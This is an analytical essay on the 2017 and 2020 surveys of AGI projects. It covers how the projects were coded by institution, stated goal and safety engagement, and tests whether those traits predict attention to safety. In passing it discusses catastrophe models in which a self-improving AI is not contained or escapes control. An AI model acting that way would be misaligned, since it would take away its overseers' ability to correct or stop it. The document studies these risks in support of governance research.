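# Classifying AI projects by goals and institutions, and predicting their engagement with safety

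## Why might a project's goals or institution predict its attention to safety?

Since 2017, researchers have tried to classify the projects that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, as people can. They sort the projects by type of institution and stated goals, and record how much attention each gives to the dangers of its AI. The best-known classifications come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated it with a wider search.

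Regulators, funders and people weighing a job offer can rarely read an AI project's internal test results or hear its managers argue over a launch date. But they can see whether the project belongs to a university, a company or a ministry, and they can read its stated goals. If these visible traits correlated with attention to safety, outsiders would know which projects to examine first and which remedies to try. Fitzgerald and colleagues match remedies to institutions in this way, recommending attention to corporate governance for companies and review boards for academic research. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cited the 2017 survey as an inventory of projects' attitudes to ethics and safety.

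But a correlation alone would be a poor guide, because each survey covers only a few dozen projects and AI has changed a great deal since. A trait that happened to accompany caution in 2017 may not do so now. An outsider needs some reason to think that the trait causes the caution. Several writers had offered such reasons before anyone surveyed the projects, but their arguments conflict.

### Saying, doing and giving up

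Definitions of AGI vary. Everitt and colleagues reserve the term for AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Fitzgerald and colleagues mainly require breadth, and allow that an AI could be general without being highly sophisticated. In a discussion that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January, participants still regarded the concept as contested. They expected the dangers to grow with a system's reasoning, autonomy and capacity for research, whether or not it crossed any single milestone. The disagreement affects which projects count as AGI projects more than it affects the arguments about which projects will be careful about safety.

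Catastrophic risk, in this literature, is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Barrett and Baum, in a 2017 model that Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise, break one route to catastrophe into six conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence, is possible.
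2. Someone creates the initial system that starts improving itself.
3. Nobody manages to contain the process or its result.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not arrive at safe goals on its own.
6. Nothing deters it from pursuing the goals it has.

The people building the system have a direct say over whether to start, how to contain it and what goals to give it, so on this model their care could make a difference. Researchers disagree about how much care is needed. Some hold that a minor mistake in an AGI's goals could be disastrous, others that training can instil safe goals without exceptional effort, and a few dismiss the risk outright. A project may therefore ignore safety because its developers sincerely believe it needs little attention.

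Institution type, the simpler of the two visible traits, is the kind of body that houses a project: academic, government, nonprofit, private corporation, public corporation or none. A stated goal is what a project says its AI is for, which may differ from the project's actual motive. Baum noted that most of the corporate projects he found did not state profit as a goal, though many presumably seek it.

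Safety engagement, the attention a project gives to the dangers of its AI, is harder to define because the term can refer to at least three things. One is what a project says about those dangers. Expressing concern about catastrophe in a mission statement or a founder's interview takes almost no effort, and a careless project can make the same statements as a careful one.

Another form of attention to safety is what a project does, including the research it carries out, the tests it runs, and the rules it publishes for itself. Respondents volunteered examples in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion. They wanted AGI developers to publish their safety research, report which safety techniques they used on a model, track how far their models can automate AI research, and set up internal review boards. All of this takes staff and money, but a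 developer could do it and still release every product on schedule.

The last is what a project gives up, such as revenue, some control, or time in releasing a product. Some of the respondents' suggestions could require sacrifices like these, such as giving independent advisory boards a part in certain decisions, or demonstrating a system's capabilities to policymakers before deployment. They also suggested "merge and assist" clauses, in which a developer promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead. Honouring such a clause would be an enormous sacrifice, but it requires none until a rival gets close, so until then it belongs with the things a project says.

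The distinction matters because the Institute's surveys count a project as engaged if it works on making its AGI safe or if it states support for such work elsewhere. A trait could therefore predict engagement because it predicts statements of support very well, even if it doesn't predict at all whether a project will make sacrifices for safety.

### Universities and states

The early literature contains one argument for expecting universities to be careless and one for thinking that they could be made careful. The first concerns rewards. Academics earn their standing by advancing knowledge, and they still disagree about whether research should also be judged by its effects on the world. Fitzgerald and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Baum, say that AI has traditionally put intellectual merit first and that AGI is especially attractive because the field has long regarded it as its "grand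 dream". They argue that a project with intellectual motives is therefore more likely to treat building AGI as worthwhile in itself and to pay little attention to the possible consequences. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because a graduate student gets a doctorate for making the system work, and an examiner is unlikely to ask what harm it might do if it worked too well.

The argument deserves slightly less credit as a prediction because this wording appeared three years after the first survey, in a report that also contained data. But the mechanism does not depend on the count, and it would have been a reasonable guess in 2009.

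Yampolskiy and Fox proposed in 2013 that research institutions set up boards with the power to restrict AGI work that is too dangerous, modeled on the boards that review research on human subjects. Universities could build on existing practice, since they already have such review boards and their researchers are used to asking permission before experimenting on people. Software start-ups usually have no such habit. However, the proposal gives no reason to expect more care from universities until they adopt it. It would also require a large change in what boards consider, because existing boards protect the people who take part in a study, while a dangerous AGI would also threaten people outside it.

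Rivalry between states could lead their AI projects to neglect safety. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, Shulman argued in 2009 that nations would compete to build AGI for "unchallenged economic and military dominance", and that the contest could destabilise world politics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how officials in such a race, presumably between the United States and China, could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of their AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Racing would also take time and money from safety research, make it harder for rivals to cooperate on that research, and encourage secrecy, which leaves less room for public debate.

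Two things complicate the use of this argument as a predictor. First, it concerns a motive that is not confined to one type of institution. A university group working on a military grant might feel the same pressure as a government laboratory, or it might take the money and feel none. Second, classified projects publish nothing, so anyone who relies on public text cannot tell a careful one from a careless one.

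### Goertzel and Bostrom on openness

The early argument about companies is mostly about power. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who founded the open-source project OpenCog, objected in 2017 to AGI work at large corporations because he thought they tend to concentrate global wealth and bias government policy in their own favour. He preferred open-source development, in which anyone can read and reuse the code. His objection implies that large companies will be careless about safety only if we add a further premise, such as that a company able to shape the rules has less reason to fear them. Without such a premise, a company could have all the faults he describes and still test its AI thoroughly.

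*Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a petition by Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues written soon after OpenAI was founded, gives further reasons why openness might make AI safer. AI systems have found ways to reach their goals that break their designers' unstated assumptions. If the systems' workings are public, computer scientists around the world can look for such flaws and propose fixes, as they do with Linux. Openness would also show the public when a group that feels it is falling behind puts them at risk to catch up, so that they can object. An open project can also draw on a wider range of contributors than any single company or government laboratory. According to the petition, a system that people from many cultures and professions have worked on should adapt better to a complicated world, and researchers who correct one another's code should develop a sense of common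 purpose.

In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, Goertzel calls broad democratic control by far the best bet for AGI that evolves cooperatively with humanity. He has a stake in this view because he works at SingularityNET, which is building a network of AI agents that nobody owns or controls.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion in a 2017 paper on openness. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, he argued that open-source AGI could be more dangerous because it would give everyone the same code and so tighten the race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains why a tight race should matter, using companies as the example. Speed is worth more to a company when others are racing it. If one company spends less on safety and security to move faster, its competitors can expect to rank lower, which gives them an incentive to cut their own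 spending. This can continue until winning has little value. Shared code shrinks the comfortable lead that would give a project time to pause and run another test.

Part of this disagreement disappears when we specify what a project makes public. Goertzel and colleagues want transparency about what AI is for as well as how it works. Announcing a system's purpose or publishing its developer's safety methods gives competitors little help in overtaking that developer, while publishing the code helps them a good deal. So a project could satisfy some of Goertzel's demands, including the public's need to know about military uses, without doing much of what Bostrom feared.

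The remaining disagreement is about whether outside readers of the code find and repair dangerous flaws faster than the code equips new competitors. The Linux comparison is weaker than it looks, because the maintainers of an operating system can patch a hole after someone has exploited it, whereas an AGI that has escaped control may leave nobody able to issue a patch. Goertzel's case seems better for ordinary flaws in systems that people can still switch off, but Bostrom's gets stronger as the harm becomes harder to reverse.

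A project can also be both corporate and open, though Goertzel's contrast might suggest otherwise. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that open tools lower barriers to entry and allow outside auditing, but also that dominant firms have used open-source practices to entrench their position while extracting value from volunteers' contributions. The choice between open and closed is often a matter of business strategy, according to the paper, so a company may publish its code for reasons unrelated to caution.

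*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) sketches a newer institutional model, in which one or more corporations develop AGI with wide international shareholding, stronger corporate governance and a government-defined framework for responsible development. Wide shareholding could help address Goertzel's complaint about concentrated wealth. Whether the model prevents accidents depends on how good the governance and framework are.

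### What a project wants AGI for

A project has a humanitarian goal if it aims to build AGI to benefit humanity as a whole, and an intellectualist goal if it aims to build AGI for the sake of knowledge or intellectual achievement. Anyone who seriously means to benefit humanity has a direct reason to avoid causing its extinction. Wanting to understand intelligence doesn't in itself provide that reason, though someone with this goal may well have it on ordinary moral grounds.

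A third position, cosmism, holds that AGI should benefit the cosmos as a whole, and that it might do so by creating beings morally superior to humans. Fitzgerald and colleagues name two proponents, who disagree about what should happen to humans. Goertzel insisted in 2010 that "legacy humans" should decide for themselves whether to continue in the new world. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked on evolving artificial neural networks in hardware, suggested in 2005 that such a world may be worth forming even if it eliminated them, so not everyone in the field has regarded human survival as the measure of success. Yampolskiy took the opposite position from de Garis, arguing in 2013 that people should build AGIs only as expendable tools that benefit their makers.

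An outcome that the rest of the literature calls a catastrophe could count as a success for de Garis. A project that shared his views might take great care over the quality of humanity's successors but none over human survival, and the single word "safety" would describe these two concerns poorly.

The humanitarian case also has a weakness. The more good a project expects AGI to do, the more good it appears to lose with each month of delay, and people who are sure of their own benevolence may conclude that the safest course is to build AGI before somebody worse does. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in a mathematical model of an AI race that risk rises when teams strongly prefer their own AGI to a rival's, and a sense of mission could plausibly create such a preference. A humanitarian goal is therefore a stronger reason to do safety research than to slow down, so it might predict the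 second level of engagement but not the third.

### What 21 researchers expected in 2009

Eight years before the first survey of projects, Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel put the question about institutions to 21 attendees of AGI-09, a conference on AGI held in Washington in March 2009. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) is the resulting journal article, and *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) is a popular account of the same work.

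Most of the survey questions were about timing, but one set was about developers. Respondents imagined that the first AGI able to pass a Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human) came from an open-source project, then the United States military, then a private company focused on profit. For each case, they estimated the probability that the outcome would be bad for humanity.

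The researchers themselves described the answers as wildly divergent. Four respondents put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whoever the developer was. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers, so if everyone answered, the other 17 thought that the developer's identity changed the odds, but they did not agree on how. AI Impacts' later summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, reports no consensus, and Fitzgerald and colleagues say that views differed most over the relative merits of open-source and military work.

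A survey of 21 people is weak evidence. AI Impacts points out that attendees of such a conference are probably far more optimistic than most about how soon human-level AI will arrive. Eleven of the 21 came from academia, six of them doctoral students, yet none of the three cases involved a university, the institution the respondents knew best. One of the three researchers was also an advocate of open-source AGI. And the question was about outcomes, which depend on more than a project's attention to safety. Some respondents feared the AGI itself, and others feared the people who would control it. Someone who rated the military worst may have expected it to engineer AGI very well but use it for a terrible purpose. The survey does show that AGI researchers commonly believed in institutional effects well before anyone had data, and that they did not agree on the direction of those effects.

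### The patterns to look for

Each argument can be turned into something to check against a list of projects.

| Argument | What the data should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Academic rewards favour knowledge over consequences (Baum) | Academic projects engage with safety less than other projects |
| Review boards could restrain dangerous research (Yampolskiy and Fox) | Universities with boards that cover AI engage more than universities without them |
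| Corporate power is dangerous and open-source work safer (Goertzel) | Open-source projects engage more than closed corporate ones |
| Shared code tightens the race (Bostrom) | Engagement falls across the whole field as sharing spreads |
| States seek dominance (Shulman) | Projects with government or military backing engage less, or disclose less |
| Benefiting humanity requires avoiding catastrophe | Projects with humanitarian goals engage more than those with intellectualist goals |

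Bostrom's row differs from the others because his claim is about how openness affects all projects. An open project might be careful about safety itself and still leave its rivals less time to be careful. Comparing open and closed projects at a single date therefore cannot refute his claim. Refuting it would require a comparison over time, or between branches of AI that share their code to different degrees.

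An association between humanitarian goals and attention to safety may only reflect public relations. A company's communications department can write both that the company exists to benefit humanity and that it takes safety seriously. Humanitarian goals and safety engagement would then go together in public statements even if neither had any effect on the engineers. If public relations is the whole explanation, the association should be strong in what projects say, weaker in what they do, and nearly absent when caution would mean giving up a launch or a contract.

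The arguments about universities and about intellectual goals overlap. Both imply that a university group pursuing AGI for the sake of knowledge will engage little with safety, so finding many such groups that neglect it would not show whether the institution or the goal was responsible. Academic projects that aim to benefit humanity and companies that pursue AGI for knowledge are more informative. The humanitarian academic projects should neglect safety as other academic projects do if university incentives are the cause, but should look more like humanitarian companies if the goal is.

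## How did the 2017 and 2020 surveys sort AGI projects?

Checking those patterns requires a list of projects and a consistent way of labelling them. Both of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's surveys use coding, the social science method of sorting text into categories by stated rules. The researchers gathered what projects had published about themselves, along with press coverage and scholarly papers, and used this material to assign labels they could count, such as "academic" or "humanitarian". Fitzgerald and colleagues took their categories from earlier literature and their own understanding of the field, then revised them as they read. They did most of this work between June and September 2020.

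### Which projects counted

For the 2017 survey, Baum went through 11 technical surveys of AGI research, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the AGI conference and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar and followed up on the results. For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues used the same methods, covered the three years of journal issues and proceedings since the first survey, and also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also looked into projects that readers of the first survey had suggested.

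A project counted as active in 2020 if it had shown any public sign of activity from 2018 to 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The activity did not have to show progress towards AGI, because a project might do its research in private. Projects that had already shut down could still count, so the 2020 list includes Uber AI Labs. The equivalent window for 2017 ran from 2015 to 2017.

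An active project also had to be working towards AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, whether or not it used those words. This test removed 39 projects that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little or no sign of doing so. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that some of them used the term to attract attention, for example from search engines. They also left out organisations that study AGI without trying to build it, including two that focus on safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Leaving them out makes sense in a survey of projects trying to build AGI, but it means that the academic projects exclude a university group devoted entirely to making AI safe, so these data cannot show how universities as a whole approach AI safety.

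The most consequential exclusion was of groups that worked only on deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data) and related methods. Fitzgerald and colleagues omitted these groups unless they explicitly said that they were trying to build AGI. They said there were far too many such groups to examine one by one, and that including them all would have dominated the results and shown only that deep learning was popular. They also noted that researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. The list therefore includes DeepMind and OpenAI, which had both declared that ambition, but not Google Brain, another of Google's research groups.

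This was a reasonable way to limit the work, but it is poorly suited to the field now because chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on deep learning. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that if AGI could come from these techniques, the field would look substantially different from how they had described it.

The exclusion also held deep-learning groups to a stricter standard. They had to say they were aiming for AGI, while groups working on cognitive architectures, which are computational models of how a whole mind is organised, did not. For example, the list includes ACT-R, at Carnegie Mellon University, although it is a theory of human cognition and software for simulating it, and its website discusses only academic research. A group that has never claimed to be building AGI has little reason to publish an opinion on whether AGI is dangerous, so its silence is weaker evidence that it is neglecting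 safety than the silence of a company that advertises AGI on its home page.

### The categories and the rules for using them

The coders recorded seven attributes for each project. The three that matter most here are institution type, stated goal and safety engagement.

| Attribute | Category | What puts a project in it |
|---|---|---|
| Institution type | Academic | It belongs to a college or university |
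| | Government | It belongs to a local or national government, for example as a national laboratory; public universities count as academic |
| | Nonprofit | Its institution is formally a nonprofit and is not academic |
| | Private corporation | Its institution is for-profit and does not issue public stock |
| | Public corporation | Its institution is for-profit and issues public stock |
| | None | It has no formal institution |
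| Stated goal | Animal welfare | AGI is to benefit nonhuman animals |
| | Ecocentrism | AGI is to benefit natural ecosystems |
| | Humanitarianism | AGI is to benefit humanity as a whole, including by solving general problems such as poverty and disease |
| | Intellectualism | AGI is an intellectual achievement in itself, or a means to other intellectual goals |
| | Profit | AGI is to make money for its builders |
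| | Transhumanism | AGI is to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including itself |
| | Unspecified | The coders found too little to decide |
| Safety engagement | Active | The project makes dedicated efforts to address AGI safety |
| | Moderate | It acknowledges safety issues but makes no dedicated effort |
| | Dismissive | It argues that concerns about AGI safety are incorrect or misguided |
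| | Unspecified | The coders found too little to decide |

A project could have two institution types and any number of goals, but only one level of safety engagement.

The coders assigned goals based only on explicit statements by the project and its team, especially its leaders. They ignored the surrounding context and any statements by a parent organisation, so they coded a company as "profit" only if it said it was seeking profit. For example, Graphen, an American company that sells what it calls "enterprise-ready" AI products, has a humanitarian code and no profit code.

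The rule stops coders from guessing at motives, but it makes the profit category almost useless for measuring which projects want to make money. Only 3 of the 45 corporate projects in 2020 have the code, and even those are a loose fit, because the definition requires that AGI should make money for its builders. Curious AI, a Finnish company, was given the code for promising savings and new business opportunities to its customers. The same rule probably explains why the data include no projects with a goal of military advantage or personal gain, both of which earlier writers on AGI had worried about, since few projects would admit to either.

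The coders needed a rule for projects that take safety seriously but also dismiss other people's fears. They counted a project that was both active and dismissive as active, and one that was both moderate and dismissive as moderate. For example, they marked Susaro, a small company led by Richard Loosemore, as active. Its website promises systems with an "unprecedented degree of safety", but Loosemore has written that a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios is logically incoherent.

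Fitzgerald and colleagues rightly point out that a project may consistently accept some concerns and reject others. But the rule always settles mixed evidence in the project's favour, so an "active" code does not show that anyone there is worried. The founder of Monad, another small company, held that people who build AGI properly need not think about its safety. The coders took this to imply that proper design includes safety, and chose "moderate". The survey counts active and moderate projects as engaged, so Monad counts as engaged. A project that publishes nothing about safety counts as not engaged, however careful it is.

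The surveys also recorded whether each project's source code was openly available, available on request or unavailable. Military connections could be present, absent or unspecified, and even a military agency's grant for basic research counted as a connection. In 2020, nine projects had such a connection, two had none, and the coders could not tell for the other 61. Nationality covered a lead country and any partner countries. Size was divided into five bands, from about five or fewer full-time staff to about 50 or more, adjusted for factors such as funding and publications.

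### Three projects, coded

AERA is led by Kristinn Thórisson at Reykjavik University in Iceland, so its institution type is academic. To find its goals, the coders followed a link from Thórisson's web page to the ethics policy of AERA's partner, the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines. The policy commits the institute to advancing scientific understanding, which they coded as intellectualist, and to applying that knowledge "for the benefit and betterment of humankind", which they coded as humanitarian. It also mentions "life on Earth" in passing, a hint of ecocentrism, but they did not add that code because the rest of the text pointed elsewhere. They marked AERA active on safety because its researchers had published on keeping an AGI safe while it improves itself. The researchers argued that certain design principles would make safety easy to achieve, but AERA still counted as active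 because they had studied the problem, however serious they thought it was.

AGi3 is a private corporation in Los Angeles, founded by Peter Voss in 2013. It has a profit code because its website states the goal of "developing and commercializing" AGI, and a humanitarian code because Voss predicted in a 2015 interview that AGI would solve many of humanity's problems. In the same interview he said that AGI involved "risks and dangers", which is the survey's only evidence for coding AGi3 as moderate. The interview was five years old by the 2020 survey, which required projects to have been active within the previous three years but accepted older statements.

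Baum coded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2017. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues added "private corporation" because OpenAI had set up a capped-profit company, which limits what investors can earn, under the nonprofit's ownership in 2019. OpenAI's only goal code is humanitarian, because it wanted AGI that "leads to a good outcome for humans". Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 did not affect the coding because an investment is not a statement of goals. The coders marked OpenAI as active on safety because its stated mission included safe AGI and it was working with DeepMind on long-term safety research.

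AGi3 and OpenAI thus both count as engaged humanitarian projects, AGi3 because of an interview and OpenAI partly because of published research. The separate codes "moderate" and "active" preserve some of that difference, but merging them removes it.

### What the surveys counted

Baum identified 45 projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald and colleagues identified 72 in 37 countries, counting the countries of partners. The projects' lead institutions were in only 23 countries.

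Of the 72 projects, 39 were at least partly in private corporations, 15 in academic institutions, 6 in public corporations, 6 in nonprofits and 3 in government, while 7 had no institution. The counts add up to 76 because four projects had two types of institution. Humanitarian goals were the most common, stated by 38 projects, followed by intellectualist goals, stated by 26. Five projects stated transhumanist goals, and three each stated profit, ecocentrism and animal welfare as goals. Eighteen stated no goal that the coders could identify, and 19 stated more than one.

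These totals count every project once, whatever its size. The largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest, some of which were one person's hobby. Only four projects were large: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The totals therefore show how many groups of each kind existed but reveal very little about where most of the work was done.

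Differences between the 2017 and 2020 totals also don't necessarily reflect changes in the field, because the 2020 survey drew on sources that Baum had not used. Those sources supplied 26 of the survey's 39 new projects: 14 from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and 1 from a reader. All 14 Crunchbase projects were private corporations, as one would expect from a database of companies, whereas the journals and conference proceedings central to the 2017 search would tend to turn up academics.

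Fitzgerald and colleagues reconstructed the 2017 list, starting by recoding the original 45 projects under the updated rules. Using dates on project websites and Internet Archive copies of those sites, they found that 24 of their newly identified projects had already been active between 2015 and 2017. They also found one project, BasicAI, that had been active in 2017 but had since stopped. That brought the 2017 total to 70. Of these, 57 were still active in 2020, and another 15 had become active since 2017, for a 2020 total of 72.

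The table gives all three sets of figures under the same coding rules. The percentages are calculated from the counts and can add up to more than 100% because a project may have more than one code.

| | Fitzgerald and colleagues: original 45 projects, recoded | 2017 as reconstructed (70) | 2020 (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private corporation | 11 (24%) | 32 (46%) | 39 (54%) |
| Academic | 20 (44%) | 21 (30%) | 15 (21%) |
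| Public corporation | 6 (13%) | 6 (9%) | 6 (8%) |
| Nonprofit | 5 (11%) | 6 (9%) | 6 (8%) |
| Government | 4 (9%) | 4 (6%) | 3 (4%) |
| No institution | 2 (4%) | 4 (6%) | 7 (10%) |
| Humanitarian goal | 19 (42%) | 33 (47%) | 38 (53%) |
| Intellectualist goal | 23 (51%) | 28 (40%) | 26 (36%) |
| Profit goal | 1 (2%) | 4 (6%) | 3 (4%) |

The share of projects at private corporations appears to rise by about 30 percentage points between the surveys, but about 21 of those points come from the wider search and fewer than 9 from change over time. The remaining rise could mean that AGI research had become profitable in the short term, or only that interest in all kinds of AI was growing. Academic projects declined because several ended when the professor in charge retired or took another job.

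The reconstructed figure for 2017 is probably still too low. Of the original 45 projects, 12 had become inactive by 2020, compared with only one of the 25 that the researchers added with hindsight. Small start-ups and GitHub projects seem unlikely to have lasted so much better than university research groups. More likely, the 2020 search missed some projects that had existed in 2017 and then disappeared. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this unlikely, because profiles on Crunchbase and GitHub tend to stay online after a project ends, but the difference in survival rates is evidence against their view. If the added projects had become inactive at the same rate as the original ones, the 24 survivors would be what remained of about 33. The total might therefore have fallen slightly by 2020, instead of rising from 70 to 72.

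The 2020 figure is probably also too low, but for a different reason. Six of the projects that the researchers traced back to 2017 were not publicly visible then, so no survey could have found them. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore suggest that about six more projects were active but not publicly visible in 2020.

### Would another coder agree?

Researchers who code text usually test their categories by having two people label the same material separately. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction would matter for the 2020 survey, in which 18 projects were coded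 as active on safety, 12 as moderate, 4 as dismissive and 38 as unspecified. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 37% of the time.

Fitzgerald and colleagues give no figure for agreement between coders. They describe their method as "fundamentally interpretive", say that different researchers may read the same data differently, and advise readers to treat the results for goals more loosely than the rest. For example, DeepMind listed climate change among the problems it hoped to address. That goal could be humanitarian, ecocentric or both, and the coders chose humanitarian because DeepMind's sentence was about helping humanity.

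The closest thing to a test of the coding came when Fitzgerald and colleagues recoded the 2017 projects. They corrected only six errors or oversights, two about safety and two about goals, which is a small number for 45 projects with seven attributes each. But the recoding was not an independent check, because Baum wrote the first survey alone and co-wrote the second.

The 2020 survey gives the evidence for its codes project by project, and some of the decisions are hard to reconcile. CommAI, a Facebook project, is coded "moderate" on safety because Facebook helped found the Partnership on AI, an industry body that expresses concern about AI safety. Microsoft was also a founding partner, yet Microsoft Research AI is "unspecified". Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, is "active" because of a slogan describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable,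 but Mauhn, a Belgian company whose motto states a focus on "ethics and safety", is only "moderate". Leabra, an academic project, is "active" in its own entry, but the introduction to the appendix gives it as an example of a project that should be "moderate".

Most of these disagreements are about neighbouring categories, and some stop mattering once "active" and "moderate" are merged. The Microsoft case is different because it affects whether a project counts as engaged at all. The survey has only 30 engaged projects, so a few such decisions would noticeably change any percentage calculated for a single type of institution.

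The source material has limits that better coding would not fix. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched only in English, so they probably missed projects that publish in other languages. They also did no interviews, which they recommend for future research. With only published text, they could not tell whether a project that made reassuring statements about safety really cared about it, or whether a project that said nothing was neglecting it.

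These two kinds of mistakes need not cancel out, because they may affect different institutions. A company that wants customers, investors and recruits has reasons to publish a mission statement and a page about responsible AI, while a professor's project page may just list the papers and the code. Public text could therefore make companies look more careful than universities even if they behaved the same way.

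## Did institution or stated goal predict safety engagement in the surveys?

In 2017, Baum reported two clusters of projects. Corporate projects tended to say their goal was to benefit humanity and were more likely to be active on safety, while academic projects tended to say their goal was to advance knowledge and were less likely to be active on safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues found the same clusters in 2020 and noted that many projects in the academic cluster had funding from military research agencies.

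The first half of this claim, which links institutions to goals, is well supported. In 2020, 12 of the 15 academic projects stated an intellectualist goal, compared with 11 of the 45 corporate ones. (Soar, which the University of Michigan shares with a spin-off company, counts in both groups.) Humanitarian goals were more common among corporate projects (26 of 45) than academic ones (6 of 15).

The link to safety is much weaker. Fitzgerald and colleagues give the codes for every project, so readers can count the projects in each cluster. Of the 26 corporate projects with a humanitarian goal, 15 were engaged on safety. Of the 12 academic projects with an intellectualist goal, the supposedly careless cluster, 5 were engaged. That is 42%, the same share as on the whole list (30 of 72).

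The overview figure in the 2020 survey also outlines a group of mostly small companies that were not engaged with safety, which Fitzgerald and colleagues call a third major cluster in their online summary. According to the appendix codes, 23 purely corporate projects were not engaged, and 19 of those were in the two smallest size bands. This group is larger than the group of engaged humanitarian companies. Overall, more corporate projects in 2020 were unengaged with safety than engaged.

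### How strong was the association?

The table divides the 72 projects by institution type and then by stated goal. "Engaged" combines active and moderate projects, and the last column counts only the active ones.

| Group | Projects | Engaged | Active only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely corporate | 42 | 19 (45%) | 9 (21%) |
| Purely academic | 13 | 5 (38%) | 4 (31%) |
| Purely nonprofit | 4 | 3 (75%) | 3 (75%) |
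| Purely government | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No institution | 7 | 1 (14%) | 0 |
| Two institution types | 4 | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) |
| | | | |
| Only humanitarian | 20 | 11 (55%) | 7 (35%) |
| Only intellectualist | 11 | 4 (36%) | 3 (27%) |
| Humanitarian and intellectualist only | 12 | 4 (33%) | 3 (25%) |
| Other goals or combinations | 11 | 4 (36%) | 3 (27%) |
| No stated goal | 18 | 7 (39%) | 2 (11%) |
| | | | |
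| All projects | 72 | 30 (42%) | 18 (25%) |

Fitzgerald and colleagues report many of these counts but no measure of how strong the associations are. The odds ratios and tests that follow are new calculations from their codes.

Stated goal predicted engagement with safety better than institution did, but neither predicted it well. Among purely corporate projects, 19 were engaged and 23 were not, so the odds of engagement were about 0.83. Among purely academic projects, the odds were 5 to 8, or about 0.63. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.3, where 1 would mean no difference. The same calculation for purely humanitarian against purely intellectualist projects gives about 2.1.

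Groups this small can differ by chance, and Fisher's exact test measures how easily. The corporate and academic groups together contain 55 projects, of which 24 were engaged with safety. If the 24 "engaged" labels were assigned at random among the 55 projects, the split between companies and universities would be at least as uneven as the real one about 75% of the time, which is a p-value of 0.75. For the two goals, the p-value is about 0.46. Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat chance as an unlikely explanation.

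A significance test is usually used to judge whether a pattern in a sample could be due to chance in what was sampled. Fitzgerald and colleagues were trying to find every project, and a complete census involves no sampling, so 45% would simply be higher than 38%. The test is still useful if we treat the list as one product of a process that keeps generating new projects. It then indicates whether the difference in 2020 gives us much reason to expect a similar difference among future projects. It doesn't account for errors in the codes or for projects that the searches missed, which probably differ systematically from the others.

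Institution type may still matter despite the high p-values, because there were too few academic projects for the test to detect anything but a very large gap. If 19 of the 42 companies were engaged, the academic figure would have had to fall to 1 in 13 for the p-value to drop below 0.05.

Another way to judge a predictor is to count the mistakes it prevents. Someone who guessed "not engaged" for all 72 projects would be right 42 times. Knowing each project's institution type would raise this to 44, only by changing the guess to "engaged" for the four pure nonprofits. Knowing the stated goals instead would also give 44, by changing the guess for the purely humanitarian projects. A guesser who used both, and picked out the corporate projects with a humanitarian goal, would be right 46 times. Even these gains are overstated, because the guesser chooses the rules after seeing the answers.

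The gap between companies and universities also depends on a few debatable coding decisions. Paul Rosenbloom, who leads the academic project Sigma, said in a 2013 interview that he doubted whether superhuman general intelligence was possible, but also explored what might follow if it was. The coders labeled Sigma "unspecified", but they could have chosen "moderate" under their rule for projects that accept some concerns and reject others. That would have put academic projects at 6 of 13 (46%), just ahead of companies.

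The coding of some corporate projects is also debatable. AIBrain's chief scientist had worked on AI safety before, though not for AIBrain, and a presentation by the Russian company Mind Simulation lists "friendliness" among its principles. The coders marked safety engagement as unspecified for both, and for ANSNA, an academic project whose creator worked for a professor who had written about AGI safety. If we counted all four projects as engaged with safety, the academic share would be 7 of 13 (54%) and the corporate share 21 of 42 (50%).

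### Acknowledging a danger and working on it

The last column of the table counts only projects with dedicated safety efforts, which made up 31% of academic projects and 21% of corporate ones. Companies had a higher overall engagement rate only because 10 corporate projects were moderately engaged, compared with one academic project. These numbers are too small to show that universities did more, but they don't support the claim that universities did less, at least among projects that went beyond acknowledging the problem.

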